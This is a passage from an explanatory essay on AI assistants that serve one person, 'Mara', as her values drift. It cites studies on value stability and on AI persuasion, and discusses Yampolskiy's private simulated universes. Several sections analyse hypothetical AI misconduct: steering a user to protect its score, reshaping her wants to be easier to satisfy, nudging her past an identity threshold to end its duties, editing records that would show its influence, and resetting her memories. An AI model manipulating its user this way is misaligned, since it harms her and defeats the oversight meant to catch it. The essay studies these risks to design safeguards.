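All these calculations assume that Mara's old values can rate path Y. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that nobody can give such a rating for some choices. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if someone can learn what it is like only by having it. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what she cares about. Having a first child can be both. Paul also imagines that you are offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they say that they love it and that you can't understand until you try. Their reports are little help, since they may love it only because becoming vampires changed what they value.

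Mara's rating of 2 for the quiet life may therefore be a guess. If she would have rated it 7 had she known what it was like, her old values would give path Y 70 points, and no weighting could put path X ahead. Ratings from thousands of people who had made a similar move might help an AI predict her later satisfaction, but it would still be predicting the judgement of someone with new values.

Not every unfamiliar experience has this problem. *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge*, by Ongchoco, Davis, Paul and colleagues, contrasts seeing red for the first time with tasting an avocado and raspberry milkshake, which someone who knows the ingredients can roughly imagine. The researchers tested the distinction with a simulated agent that learned to move around a two-dimensional world, then placed it in either a larger two-dimensional world or a three-dimensional one. They count an experience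 as transformative if adapting to it takes about as much learning as starting with no useful knowledge, though they treat this as a matter of degree.

Suppose someone with Mara's background would need three months to adapt to village life, and someone starting from nothing would need twelve. Mara can then infer a good deal about village life from her past, so her rating deserves some trust. If she would need eleven months, her rating deserves much less. This is only an analogy, because the simulation measures how well an agent finds its way to a goal, not whether it can imagine how a life would feel. The simulation also doesn't detect changes in values, since an experience can be easy to adapt to and still alter what a person wants.

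Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Mara's AI could ask her that, and tell her what it knows about how others fared and whether she could go back. A month in the village might replace some of the guesswork, as long as it doesn't change her values. But the AI has to ask before it starts to steer her, which leaves the decision to Mara as she is before the change. Tomašev and colleagues cite Paul's work as a reason not to anchor people to their current values, because doing so could prevent the experiences through which values often develop. If Mara's AI took only steps that fit her old values, it could keep her from a life she would have been glad to discover.

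## Detecting and limiting drift in the person's values and mind

An AI can apply a rule about Mara's earlier and later values only if it notices that they have changed and has some idea why. Suppose she told it at 40 to keep 10% of her money in shares, and at 45 she asks for 30%. Five things could explain the request.

| Explanation | Example | How the AI could check |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | She is in a bold mood and would say 10% next week | Ask again on several different days |
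| New factual belief | She has learned that her pension is safer than she thought | Ask what she would want if the pension were not safe |
| Endorsed value change | She has thought it over and cares less about security | Ask for her reasons, and ask a year later whether she is still glad |
| Undirected drift | Her taste for risk has crept up without her noticing | Show her dated records and ask what she makes of the difference |
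| Change caused by the AI | It keeps showing her stories about successful investors | Compare subjects it discusses with her and subjects it avoids |

The explanations can overlap. Mara's assistant might persuade her to care about animal suffering, and she might be glad of it for the rest of her life. So the AI has to consider both what caused a change and whether she endorses it. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. An AI that kept Mara as she was would fail the second requirement.

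A changed belief can look like a changed value, as when Mara stops taking a medicine because a trial showed that it does nothing. A sceptic could say that every apparent change of values is really a change of belief, and that a person who comes to love poetry has only found a new way to get pleasure. Ammann (2023) replies in *Premise one* that people meet situations they had never imagined, and can't already have held a value about each one.

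A change can also replace an old value, add a new one, or make an old one more precise. Ammann's example of the last is a woman who used to think honesty meant not saying false things and now thinks it also rules out misleading people. If Mara's view changed this way, she would stop telling tactful half-truths. To an AI that recorded only her choices, this would look like a reversal, but she would say she takes the same value more seriously.

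### How acceptable steps add up

Drift is hard to stop because the person who judges each change has already been altered by the earlier ones. Suppose Mara at 40 gives comfort an importance of 20 out of 100, and would refuse to become someone who gave it more than 50. Both numbers then rise by 3 points a year. At 51 she gives comfort 53 points, which is over the limit she set at 40, but her limit is now 83, so she sees nothing wrong. A test that compared her with her current limit each year would have passed her every time.

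The direction of the steps matters as much as their size. If something pushes one of Mara's values the same way by 1 point a year, that value moves 100 points in a century. If each 1-point step is equally likely to go up or down, the value typically ends the century only about √100 = 10 points from where it started. A steady push, whether from illness, circumstances or an assistant, is therefore far more dangerous to any single value than random wandering. Random wandering can still change her a great deal if it affects hundreds of values at once.

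### How often people contradict themselves

To recognise drift, an AI needs a measure of how much Mara's answers vary when nothing has changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured this variation for moral choices. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, using eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They took part in up to five sessions of 60 choices each, with up to three days between sessions. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

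On average, these people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. If Mara departs from her usual answer 10% of the time and the AI asks her 20 familiar questions, about two answers will differ even though her values are the same. The probability of five or more differing is about 4%.

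The instability made people harder to predict. The researchers fitted models to each person's choices and tested them on choices left out of the fitting. They compared the 147 participants who were stable in every respect with the 153 whose answers to repeated questions varied and whose choices also followed different patterns from session to session. For one type of personal model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. In this group, models fitted to a single session were also less accurate the further ahead they predicted, in three of the four sessions tested. The gap between the groups was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, but that model was less accurate for every group.

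Two weeks is too short for most people's deeper values to change, so these figures reflect noise more than drift. The participants were also laypeople who made no real decisions about kidneys. But Mara's AI could use the same design. If she contradicts herself within an hour, the cause is almost certainly noise. The AI can subtract the rate of these contradictions from the rate over a year to get a better estimate of change.

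### How stable adults' values are

Two answers can't separate a lasting change from a passing one, but a third helps. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two simple models of a person's answers. In the *active updating* model, each answer starts from the previous one:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *ν*ₜ.

In the *settled dispositions* model, each answer starts from a baseline *U* that stays the same:

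*y*ₜ = *U* + *ν*ₜ.

Here *ν*ₜ is whatever happens to influence the answer on that occasion. If Mara answers 4 and later 6, the updating model predicts about 6 for her third answer. The settled model predicts about 5, because the two earlier answers are equally good evidence of her baseline.

*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) applied a more general version to 183 questions from the US General Social Survey, which interviewers had asked the same people three times, about two years apart. Across 536 sets of answers, a settled model fitted best in 71% of cases and an updating model in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Lasting change was more common in social behaviour, such as going to bars or attending church, than in private attitudes.

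An AI that hears a new answer from Mara should therefore start by expecting her to return to the old one. This is only a starting point, because the method can detect that some people in a group have changed, but not which people or how many. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) adds that the evidence for stability comes from short studies and conflicts with growing evidence from longer ones that people change after major life transitions.

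Longer studies do find change, though noise makes it look larger than it is. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and measured how well they kept their position relative to one another on nine values, where a correlation of 1 would mean that nobody changed places. The average correlation was 0.532 over one year, 0.525 over three years and 0.441 over 12. If steady change were the main reason for these low figures, the correlation should have fallen much further over three years than over one, so most of the gap between 0.532 and 1 is probably noise. Dividing 0.441 by 0.532 roughly removes the noise and gives a correlation of about 0.83 over 12 years.

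Millennials, the youngest generation, changed most. The correlation between each person's rankings of the nine values in 2008 and 2020 averaged 0.48 for Millennials and 0.64 for baby boomers. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, also found that adults' values changed, using 18 years of data on 1,209 German peace activists and 26 years on 19,566 members of the general population. All the broad groups of values they measured changed up to age 40. As people aged, they gave more weight to helping others and to safety and tradition, and less to status and success.

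These results are a weak guide to Mara's future because she hires the AI at 40 and the German data follow people only into their forties. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, the Dutch and German studies were the only earlier ones to take a true lifespan approach to adults' values. Both datasets end by 2020, before people had conversational assistants like today's, so they are useful as a rough picture of how people change without one.

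### When a shift becomes visible

Even a steady shift can take decades to detect. Suppose one of Mara's values moves by *v* = 0.05 units a year, and a single answer about it has noise with a standard deviation of *σ* = 0.3. The AI takes the average of *n* answers now and compares it with the average of *n* answers later. The difference has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). A common rule of thumb ignores any difference smaller than two standard errors, and the expected shift reaches that size after

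*t* = 2*σ*√(2/*n*) / *v* years.

With single answers, the shift takes about 17 years to pass the line, by which time the value has moved 0.85 units. Averaging 16 answers each time divides the noise by four, so the shift passes the line after about 4 years, when the value has moved 0.21 units.

Several details make the real task harder or easier:

- **Chance of detection.** When the expected shift is exactly two standard errors, the AI has only about an even chance of seeing it. For an 80% chance it must wait about 24 years with single answers, or 6 with averages of 16.
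- **Shared moods.** Sixteen answers from one afternoon all reflect the same mood. If a third of the 0.3 units, or 0.1, is noise that all the answers in a sitting share, the 4 years become about 7. The AI should spread its questions over several weeks.
- **Trends.** The AI can use the years in between as well. A line fitted to one answer a year reaches two standard errors after about 12 answers, instead of 17 years.
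- **False alarms.** If the AI tracks 50 values and checks them all every year, noise alone will set off about two alarms a year.
- **Random steps.** If the value moves 0.05 units a year in random directions, a typical shift takes about 18 years to show up with averages of 16, and nearly 300 with single answers.

Asking 16 questions about each of 50 values means 800 questions. At ten seconds each, they would take Mara a little over two hours per check, which she may find reasonable once a year but not once a week. She may also remember her earlier answers and repeat them out of habit, which would hide a real change.

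A change in the noise can be a warning too. If the noise in Mara's answers doubles from 0.3 units to 0.6, she may be ill, confused or undecided, even if her average answer hasn't changed. Sixteen answers are enough to estimate the noise to within about 18%, so the AI would notice a doubling quickly. It should then suggest a medical check before drawing any conclusion about her values.

### How far conversation with an AI moves people

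Conversation with an AI can shift opinions substantially, at least for a while. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems instructed to argue for a policy moved people's agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. Elite debaters with about eight hours of paid preparation moved it by 8.3 points. Participants gave their second rating right after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, so these figures don't show how much of the shift would last, though the settled model would predict that it fades.

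*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with an AI model was more persuasive than a written message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether chatbots can change moral judgements, which are closer to values than political opinions are. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Participants discussed half of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings. For the other half, they talked about non-moral matters with a neutral chatbot. Where the chatbot argued for stricter judgements, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1,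 and it was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed.

This is weaker evidence of lasting moral change than the title suggests. The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to move anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this out, but only 47 people came back for the follow-up. Their evidence that participants were unaware of the influence is indirect, since it comes from the two chatbots getting similar ratings for likeability and persuasiveness.

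Few studies follow people through repeated use, and none has measured how an assistant affects someone's values over ten years. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people's measured agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% over a month, while their independent thinking stayed at about 7%. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to a chatbot every day for 28 days, and emotional support from the AI shifted their preferences even when they had not chosen to receive it. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data on 770 Italian adults who discussed the same topic with an AI over four weeks, and notes that studies often measure only the immediate effect of one conversation.

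Most assistants aren't instructed to persuade, so these experiments may overstate their ordinary influence. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations and found that fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, the most common severe problem. But if Mara had one conversation with her AI every day for 30 years, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 11 conversations with this potential out of 11,000. The rates are also much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which a lifelong assistant would have often. Small distortions can compound, because someone who acts on a distorted judgement may end up in circumstances that reinforce it.

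### Safeguards and their costs

The most informative safeguard would be to compare Mara with a version of herself who never had an AI, but nobody can observe that version. The AI could instead compare Mara with similar people who don't use an assistant. If they move 0.03 units a year and she moves 0.05, the difference of 0.02 would take about 11 years to detect, even with 16 answers each time and perfect knowledge of the group's average. Ordinary differences between people could also explain such a small gap. If nearly everybody uses an assistant, no comparison group will be left.

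A designer could instead use Mara as her own comparison, much as Teng and colleagues did with their participants. The AI would randomly choose half of a list of subjects and never offer opinions on them. If her values moved by 0.4 units on the subjects it gave opinions on and 0.1 on the others, the AI probably caused much of the difference. However, she would get no advice on half the list. The comparison would also be unreliable if influence spread between subjects. For example, someone who comes to prefer an easy life will probably apply that preference to everything.

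Mara could write her own rules about acceptable change. At 40, she might accept changes that come from reading, friendship or grief, and reject changes that come from isolation or from persuasion she didn't know about. She might also approve in advance of values she is trying to acquire. Ammann describes the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of *aspiration*, in which people work towards a value that they only partly understand, as when someone sets out to appreciate fine cooking. Mara can't foresee every kind of change, so she needs a way to amend her rules, but if her values drift, she could amend the rules to suit her new values.

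A waiting period helps limit some drift. If an amendment took effect only if Mara confirmed it a year later, a passing mood or a shift caused by one conversation would have time to fade. The wait would not help against an AI that repeated its arguments every month, or against slow drift, because in both cases she would still sincerely confirm the amendment. It would also delay her by a year when she had good reasons to change the rules at once.

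Earlier versions of Mara can review slow drift because they have not drifted with her. At its simplest, she records long interviews at 40, 50 and 60, and the AI plays her the relevant parts before a major decision. This is inexpensive, and she can explain to herself what the earlier Mara had misunderstood. Software models of her earlier selves could answer new questions, but they make mistakes. If three models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be independent if the same company built all three. The earlier selves also lack what she has learned since, so it would be safer to let them delay a decision than veto it.

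Outside guardians, such as a friend and a professional, can notice changes that Mara can't see and her AI has no reason to report. If three guardians each independently have a 50% chance of spotting a harmful change, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time. That advantage shrinks if they all consult the same AI as she does, or change along with her. Mara also has to pay them and give up some privacy, and she should not choose anyone who would inherit her money if they declared her changed.

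Saved states can help reverse drift. If Mara is biological, the AI can save only records, such as her dated answers and its own model of her. A technician can use these to return the AI to an earlier version, but nobody can do the same for Mara. The AI must not be able to edit the records, or it could remove the evidence of its own influence. If Mara is an upload, the saved state could include her mind, which would make recovery more complete and theft far more serious.

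It would also help to make the AI less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that reading a general warning beforehand gave people some protection against an AI that tried to change their views. But Teng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes despite a warning, so a warning may not be enough. Another option is to limit how much the AI writes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write short messages at human speed. Even then, the AI was about as persuasive as the debaters, and Mara would have a slower, less informative adviser.

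### What the AI gains by changing her

Safeguards matter more if the AI benefits from the changes they are meant to catch. If its training rewards a certain effect on Mara, the training can strengthen whatever behaviour produces that effect, even if the AI has no plan to cause it.

An AI may have an incentive to keep Mara from changing. Suppose its score is the share of its decisions that match what she would have chosen. It now scores 90%, but would score only 70% for a year or two if she took up a new career. It can protect its score by suggesting familiar books, old friends and the usual holidays. None of these is harmful, and Mara might never notice that the AI was suggesting nothing new.

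A different score, the share of Mara's wants that the AI satisfies, could reward making her easier to satisfy. If she wants to write a good novel, the AI might satisfy half of her wants using 500 units of resources. If she wanted only pleasant evenings, it could satisfy all of her wants using 50. The AI would therefore score higher if her wants changed from the novel to pleasant evenings, as in the cases Carroll and colleagues describe.

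*Who's in Charge?* found that users of current AI systems gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies the reward in training. Although its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored answers with more potential for harm above those with less. These results could mean that short-term approval is a bad guide to what is good for people, or that people sometimes really want to hand over their decisions. Either way, a designer who trains an AI on Mara's approval ratings should not expect the ratings to discourage this kind of influence.

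The AI may also score higher by pushing her outside the definition, which would end its duties to her. Whether it does can depend on a constant added to the score for each year of service, even though the constant doesn't affect which treatment the AI would choose for her. Suppose a year of serving an ailing Mara scores −2, because many of her needs go unmet, and a year without a client scores 0. Ten years of service would score −20, so the AI does better if she stops counting as Mara. If each year of service scored 5 points more, ten years would score +30, and the AI would do better by keeping her inside the definition. It might then resist a change that she wanted.

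If the test compares a person with a fixed record of her earlier self, an AI can easily push her past the threshold once she is near it. With the yearly 1% loss from the earlier example, Mara would be about 72% like her recorded self after 33 years and would fail a 70% test in year 36. An AI that caused a further 3% loss in year 33 could end its duties three years early, and it would be hard to prove that the AI had caused such a small change.

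The designer can reduce this incentive by making the AI's duty of care continue after Mara stops fitting the definition, so that the AI gains nothing from the change. The designer could also credit the AI, when she stops fitting, with the score it could have expected if she had still fit. Somebody would have to estimate that score, and the AI could try to influence the estimate. In either case, someone other than the AI should measure how closely she matches the definition and decide when she no longer fits it.

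### When she no longer fits the definition

Suppose Mara is 76, has 600 units left, and scores 69% on a test with a 70% threshold. If the measurement has a standard error of 3 points, there is roughly a 37% chance that her true score is still above the threshold. The AI should therefore do nothing irreversible until someone has repeated the measurement and looked for a cause. It should keep paying for her food, home and medical care, because she needs them as much as she did before the test.

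The simplest response is to serve the successor, who keeps all 600 units and gives the instructions. This works well for a change that Mara wanted beforehand and still endorses, such as decades of religious practice that made her a different sort of person. But serving the successor gives the definition very little practical effect and rewards manipulation. If a fraudster spent three years changing Mara until she wanted to give him her savings, an AI that served the successor would send them to him.

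Dividing the money can protect both the present Mara and the plans of the earlier Mara, who earned it. If care costs 25 units a year, the AI could reserve 400 units, enough until she is 92, and spend the other 200 on the purposes the earlier Mara named. But if she lived to 95, her care would cost 475 units, more than the reserve. The AI should therefore keep the 200 units available for as long as she might need them for care, so the earlier Mara's purposes may get nothing for many years.

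A guardian is the better choice if Mara is ill or someone may have manipulated her, because the decision then depends on facts that no formula covers. The guardian can refuse a suspicious payment and approve an unusual holiday that Mara would enjoy. But guardians are slow and cost money, and they may impose their own idea of a sensible life. The AI should not choose the guardian, since it could choose one who rarely objects to its actions. Mara can name two or three people in advance and have an outside body confirm that the one who takes over has nothing to gain.

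Restoring an earlier state sometimes requires no exotic technology. If a medicine has made Mara reckless, her doctor can change it. If her AI talked her into a new outlook, a technician can reset the AI, and Mara can hear the other side and take a few months to think. If she still holds the new outlook after that, the case for restoring the old one is much weaker.

For an upload, restoration could mean loading a backup. Replacing the successor with a copy from five years ago would destroy five years of memories and relationships, and on some views of identity it would kill her. Running the old copy alongside her avoids this but creates two claimants to the 600 units. Mara could limit the damage by authorising a restoration only within, say, 30 days of a sudden change, such as an attack on the computer that runs her. After that, the AI would need the successor's consent.

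## When the AI runs the whole world the person lives in

Doctors, friends and sealed records can help correct Mara's AI because the AI doesn't control them. If the AI ran the whole world she lived in, it would create her friends and could rewrite her records. Yampolskiy proposed such worlds in 2019 so that nobody would have to merge different people's values, and a journal published the proposal in 2022 as *Metaverse*.

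### A universe for each person

In an *individual simulated universe*, a superintelligent AI acts as one person's entire environment and keeps adjusting it to her idealised values, as worked out by personal CEV. If Mara wants snow and her neighbour wants a beach, each gets a universe and neither has to compromise. The AI also generates the other people in Mara's universe. Yampolskiy imagines them as philosophical zombies, which act like people but experience nothing.

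The world doesn't have to be fair or comfortable. Mara could live as a queen, a slave or a villain, or face dangers that grow with her skill, as in a video game. Another superintelligence would run the physical world and divide its resources between the universes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy considers it much easier to align an AI with one individual than with eight billion. Humanity would only have to agree on how to run the machinery that supports the universes.

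The proposal covers how to merge different people's values and assumes that the rest of alignment, learning a person's values and representing them in a computer, is solved. Yampolskiy also assumes that the AI won't manipulate its user to get better feedback. If one of the AIs did fail, he expects the damage to stay inside its simulation. That might protect people outside the simulation, but it wouldn't protect Mara, who lives in it.

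His own later views make these assumptions hard to accept. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he recommended virtual worlds to people who will no longer have to work, but also said that nobody could control a general superintelligence. If he is right about control, any AI capable of running these universes would be too dangerous to put in charge of one.

Yampolskiy suggests that in the early years, when the AI may not yet understand its user well, she could state her wishes in very precise language. He quotes a wish for immortality that specifies how fast wounds should heal and which phrase makes the speaker younger. The wish is for a healthy version of "my current body containing my current mental state". An AI that took those words literally might never let Mara's mind change. A looser reading would allow change but set no limit on it, so the wish still needs a persistence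 criterion. Yampolskiy admits that the wording is far from foolproof.

### A living body or an emulated mind

Mara could enter her universe in two ways. Her living body could lie in a room where robots feed and wash it while she experiences the simulation, or an upload of her could live inside the simulation.

Yampolskiy remarks that living users probably keep a stronger continuity of identity. This is clearly true if Mara is an organism, since she remains the same animal whatever happens in the simulation. It's less clear if her identity depends on her psychology. A living brain protects her from being copied or sped up, but it doesn't preserve her friendships, projects or tastes once the AI has replaced everything around her. After thirty years, she could have as little in common with the Mara who entered as an upload would.

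### Snapshots, resets and the undo button

Yampolskiy suggests giving each snapshot of a person its own universe. If technicians scanned Mara on every birthday from 40 to 60, she would have 21 universes and her neighbour would have one. Somebody would have to decide whether all 21 share one person's allotment of computing power, so people who no longer argue about values could still argue about resources.

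Resetting an upload would let an AI keep satisfaction high by erasing the upload's memory of whatever went badly. Suppose each year has a 30% chance of disappointing Mara, and the AI resets her to the start of every year that does. She then lives about 1.43 years for each year she remembers. By the time she remembers 50 good years, she has lived through about 71, including about 21 bad years she doesn't remember.

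A step-by-step test wouldn't detect the deletions, because each year she remembers developed from the one before. But the AI remembers the deleted years, so it gets better at handling her while she learns nothing about it.

The proposed undo button would reverse actions or experiences that a user regrets. If Mara quarrels with a friend and the AI restores only the friendship, she may still remember the quarrel and learn from it. If the AI also removes her experience of the quarrel, the undo is a small reset. Regret is one of the few signs that a change has gone wrong, so an AI that erases regretted experiences also erases evidence of its own mistakes.

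### Forgetting that the world is simulated

Yampolskiy thinks it is probably desirable for users to forget that they are in a simulation, so that they avoid *solipsism syndrome*, a feeling that nothing outside one's own mind is real. To forget this, Mara would also have to forget deciding to enter, and perhaps much of the life that led to the decision. A fixed-reference test based on her last day outside could then show a large loss on her first day inside.

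Forgetting also affects her instructions. Suppose that before entering, Mara tells the AI to wake her after ten years. This works like an advance directive, because she can't revoke an instruction she has forgotten. If, after ten years, she begs not to lose her simulated children, the AI has to choose between her current wish and the instruction she gave when she still understood what she was choosing.

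Rodley (2025), in *The Virtual Society*, lists five properties of Nozick's experience machine. Life in it is separate from real life, its events follow a script, the user doesn't know she is in it, nobody else is there, and she can't choose to leave. Rodley defends life in what Chalmers calls a *reality machine*, which has only the first property. A private universe whose user has forgotten that it is simulated has all five properties except the script. Rodley answers the charge of deception by arguing that people who know they are in a simulation aren't deceived, but this doesn't apply to a user who has forgotten.

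### Visits and shared worlds

Yampolskiy would let people visit one another's universes, play as other characters, and return with new values. Their own universes would then adapt to those values. These visits matter because they expose Mara to influences that her own AI did not create. But if she spends a year as a sea captain with no memory of being Mara, then under a psychological test of identity she would stop being Mara when she arrives and become Mara again when she returns. The AI would need a rule that reserves her universe for her while she is away.

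People could also share a universe, with a "divorce" option for anyone who wants to leave. Suppose satisfaction is 100 minus the difference between the level of challenge a person wants and the level her world offers. Mara wants a challenge level of 80, and her husband wants 40. In separate worlds, each would score 100. In a shared world set at 60, each would score 80, and they may gladly accept the lower score to be together.

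Mara can use her right to leave only if she knows there is somewhere else to go, so she can't have forgotten that her world is simulated. The AI must also keep enough resources in reserve to run a separate universe for her. Even then, if she has spent twenty years getting used to 60 points of challenge, the 80-point world she wanted at the start may no longer suit her.

### How a person and her world can drift together

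In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, a person's circumstances changed independently of her assistant, but in a private universe the AI creates them. It adapts the world to Mara as she gets used to it, and there may be nothing outside to limit how far she or the world changes.

Let *m* be how much challenge Mara wants and *w* how much her world offers, with both starting at 80. Each year the AI closes half of the gap between her world and her values. Mara closes a fifth of the gap from her side, because people adapt to the way they live. The world also slips a tenth of the way towards 20, perhaps because easy worlds are cheaper to run. The two updates are

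*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + 0.5(*m*ₜ − *w*ₜ) + 0.1(20 − *w*ₜ)

*m*ₜ₊₁ = *m*ₜ + 0.2(*w*ₜ − *m*ₜ).

| Year | Challenge Mara wants | Challenge her world offers | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 77 | 70 | 93 |
| 10 | 68 | 62 | 94 |
| 30 | 48 | 45 | 96 |
| 50 | 37 | 35 | 98 |
| 100 | 25 | 24 | 99 |

Mara's satisfaction never falls below 92, although she ends up wanting almost the opposite of what she wanted at the start. Her values and her world can settle only at 20, because her values keep changing until they match her world, and a world that matches her values keeps drifting until it reaches 20.

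A weaker pull slows Mara down but doesn't change where she ends up. At the rate above, she covers half of the remaining distance about every 26 years. If the world slipped by only a hundredth each year, covering half would take her about 245 years. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those 245 years in about three months.

Adaptation alone isn't enough to cause this. If the world starts at 80 and has no pull of its own, nothing moves. But a mistake at the start can have a lasting effect. If the AI wrongly starts the world at 20, again with no pull, Mara and the world meet at about 63. Her satisfaction rises from 40 to 100, which looks like the AI learning her values, though part of the rise comes from Mara adapting to the world.

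Outside influences would limit the drift. Suppose friends and work in the physical world draw Mara a tenth of the way back towards 80 each year. She then settles at 65 and her world at 57.5, so her satisfaction is 92.5. That is lower than in the sealed universe, so a designer who chose by satisfaction score would cut her off from her friends.

The numbers are invented, and real friends wouldn't always pull her towards her old values. Some might show her that she had been wrong to want so much challenge. Outside influences can expose an error that Mara and her AI share. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, the philosopher William MacAskill argued against locking in today's best guesses about a good future, because they may contain errors that nobody can see yet. A sealed universe could lock in one person's best guesses in the same way.

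Yampolskiy might reply that the AI should follow Mara's idealised values, which need not shift whenever she gets used to something. This helps if the AI works them out once, before she enters. But then the world doesn't adapt to what she learns, and she may live for centuries by a single early calculation. If the AI instead recalculates them from the person she has become, it starts from values that its own world has shaped.

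### Whether satisfaction scores would reveal the drift

Yampolskiy suggests several ways to measure how well a universe serves its user, and warns that such measures are hard to design and easy to abuse. The simplest is to ask the user while she is inside it. In the example, she would report at least 92 every year.

She could also step outside and watch a recording of herself. This might expose a drug or a spell that had kept her happy, because its effect would wear off. It wouldn't expose slow drift, since the woman watching at year 30 has the same values as the woman in the recording.

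Yampolskiy mentions that users could give feedback after trying all the other simulations. This would give Mara a real comparison, but the result would depend on how long she stayed in each. At year 30, she would rate her own world at 96 and a world with 80 points of challenge at 68, so after a short visit she would choose to go home. If she stayed for five years and adapted at the usual rate, she would rate the challenging world at about 90 and her old one at 75. Sobel's objection to ideal advisors applies here, because each life Mara tries can change how she judges the next.

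Review by other conscious beings is more promising, because they may not have adapted to Mara's world. A friend who knew her at 40 could notice that she had given up everything difficult. But if he has spent thirty years in a universe that also drew him away from difficult things, he will see nothing wrong. Reviewers from inside Mara's world are even less useful, because the AI may have created them. So at least some reviewers would have to live outside the simulations.

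Yampolskiy also advises against an evolutionary contest between universes, which could set their superintelligent AIs against one another. Competition for users could also do milder harm. If people chose providers by average satisfaction, the provider with the sealed universe would beat the one that let Mara keep her friends.

### Worlds that supply a sense of purpose

*Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, a later paper by Ziesche and Yampolskiy, proposes virtual activities for people who lose their purpose when AI takes over their work. *Ikigai* is a Japanese word for what makes a life worth living. The AI would survey someone's interests, suggest a virtual activity, and then refine it by watching how she behaves. A doctor could treat simulated patients, and a teacher could teach simulated pupils. Someone who enjoyed exploring a simulated Earth might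 move on to other planets and later to fantasy worlds.

The refining continues until the person has found activities that bring her "perfect bliss". In the two-variable model, the refining stops when the gap closes, which could happen because the AI has found the right activity for Mara or because she has become someone whom the activity suits.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy mention a questionnaire of nine statements that could measure success. Three of them depend on other people, including "I think that my existence is needed by something or someone." In the virtual world, characters would make the user feel needed, and the AI would work out exactly how much validation each user craves. If the characters feel nothing, Mara would score highly because she falsely believes that someone there needs her. If they are conscious, the AI has created beings who do need her, in order to make her feel needed.

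They deny that this is addiction, because the activities do no harm. They also deny that it is *wireheading* (stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly), because the user has to do something to earn the feeling. But part of the dispute is whether an activity harms Mara, and the feeling can still be separated from the achievement. They even suggest that a brain implant could add pleasure to the activity. An implant that made sorting virtual pebbles blissful would meet their condition that the user do something to earn the feeling.

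Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect many people to find such worlds dystopian at first and then adjust, as people did with earlier technologies. The company Emerj makes a similar prediction about people who now insist they would never spend 80% of their waking hours in customised virtual reality. People probably would adjust, but Mara also adjusts in the two-variable model, so her acceptance would not show that the change was good for her. Ziesche and Yampolskiy recommend balancing online and offline life, mainly for the sake of exercise, diet and sleep. This balance would also give Mara contact with people the AI did not create.

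### Values that concern the real world

Yampolskiy claims that private universes are strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's values to go unsatisfied. This leaves out people who care about something beyond their own experience. Suppose Mara wants her sister to recover from an illness. Her wish isn't spiteful, but a private universe can't satisfy it. A simulated sister who recovers would make Mara feel better, but her real sister would still be ill.

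On the podcast, Yampolskiy discussed two religions that claim the same holy site, and said each could have its own in a virtual world. That would work for believers who value what the site is like, but many value it as the place where something happened, and even a perfect copy would not be the same place. Other people want to outdo real rivals, and they would gain little from beating characters the AI had created to lose.

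Shared worlds answer part of this objection, since Mara could live with her real sister. Chalmers also argues that virtual objects and events are real, so a book written in a simulation is a real achievement. Rodley notes that this defence fails if Chalmers is wrong about what is real. Chalmers compares simulations with cities because both are artificial, but Rodley finds this too quick, since cities affect each other and the rest of the physical world. Even if Chalmers is right, a person who wants to protect an actual forest needs an AI that acts outside her universe, where her wishes can again conflict with other people's.

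### The people inside the simulation

The characters might be conscious even if we call them zombies. Ziesche and Yampolskiy say that whether digital minds can be conscious is an open question, and that conscious characters would be moral patients, beings it is wrong to harm. To be convincing company for fifty years, a character may need memory, plans and something that functions like grief. If Mara's village has 200 inhabitants and there is a 10% chance that all of them are conscious, the expected number of conscious inhabitants is 20. An AI that considered only Mara would ignore most of the people it might affect.

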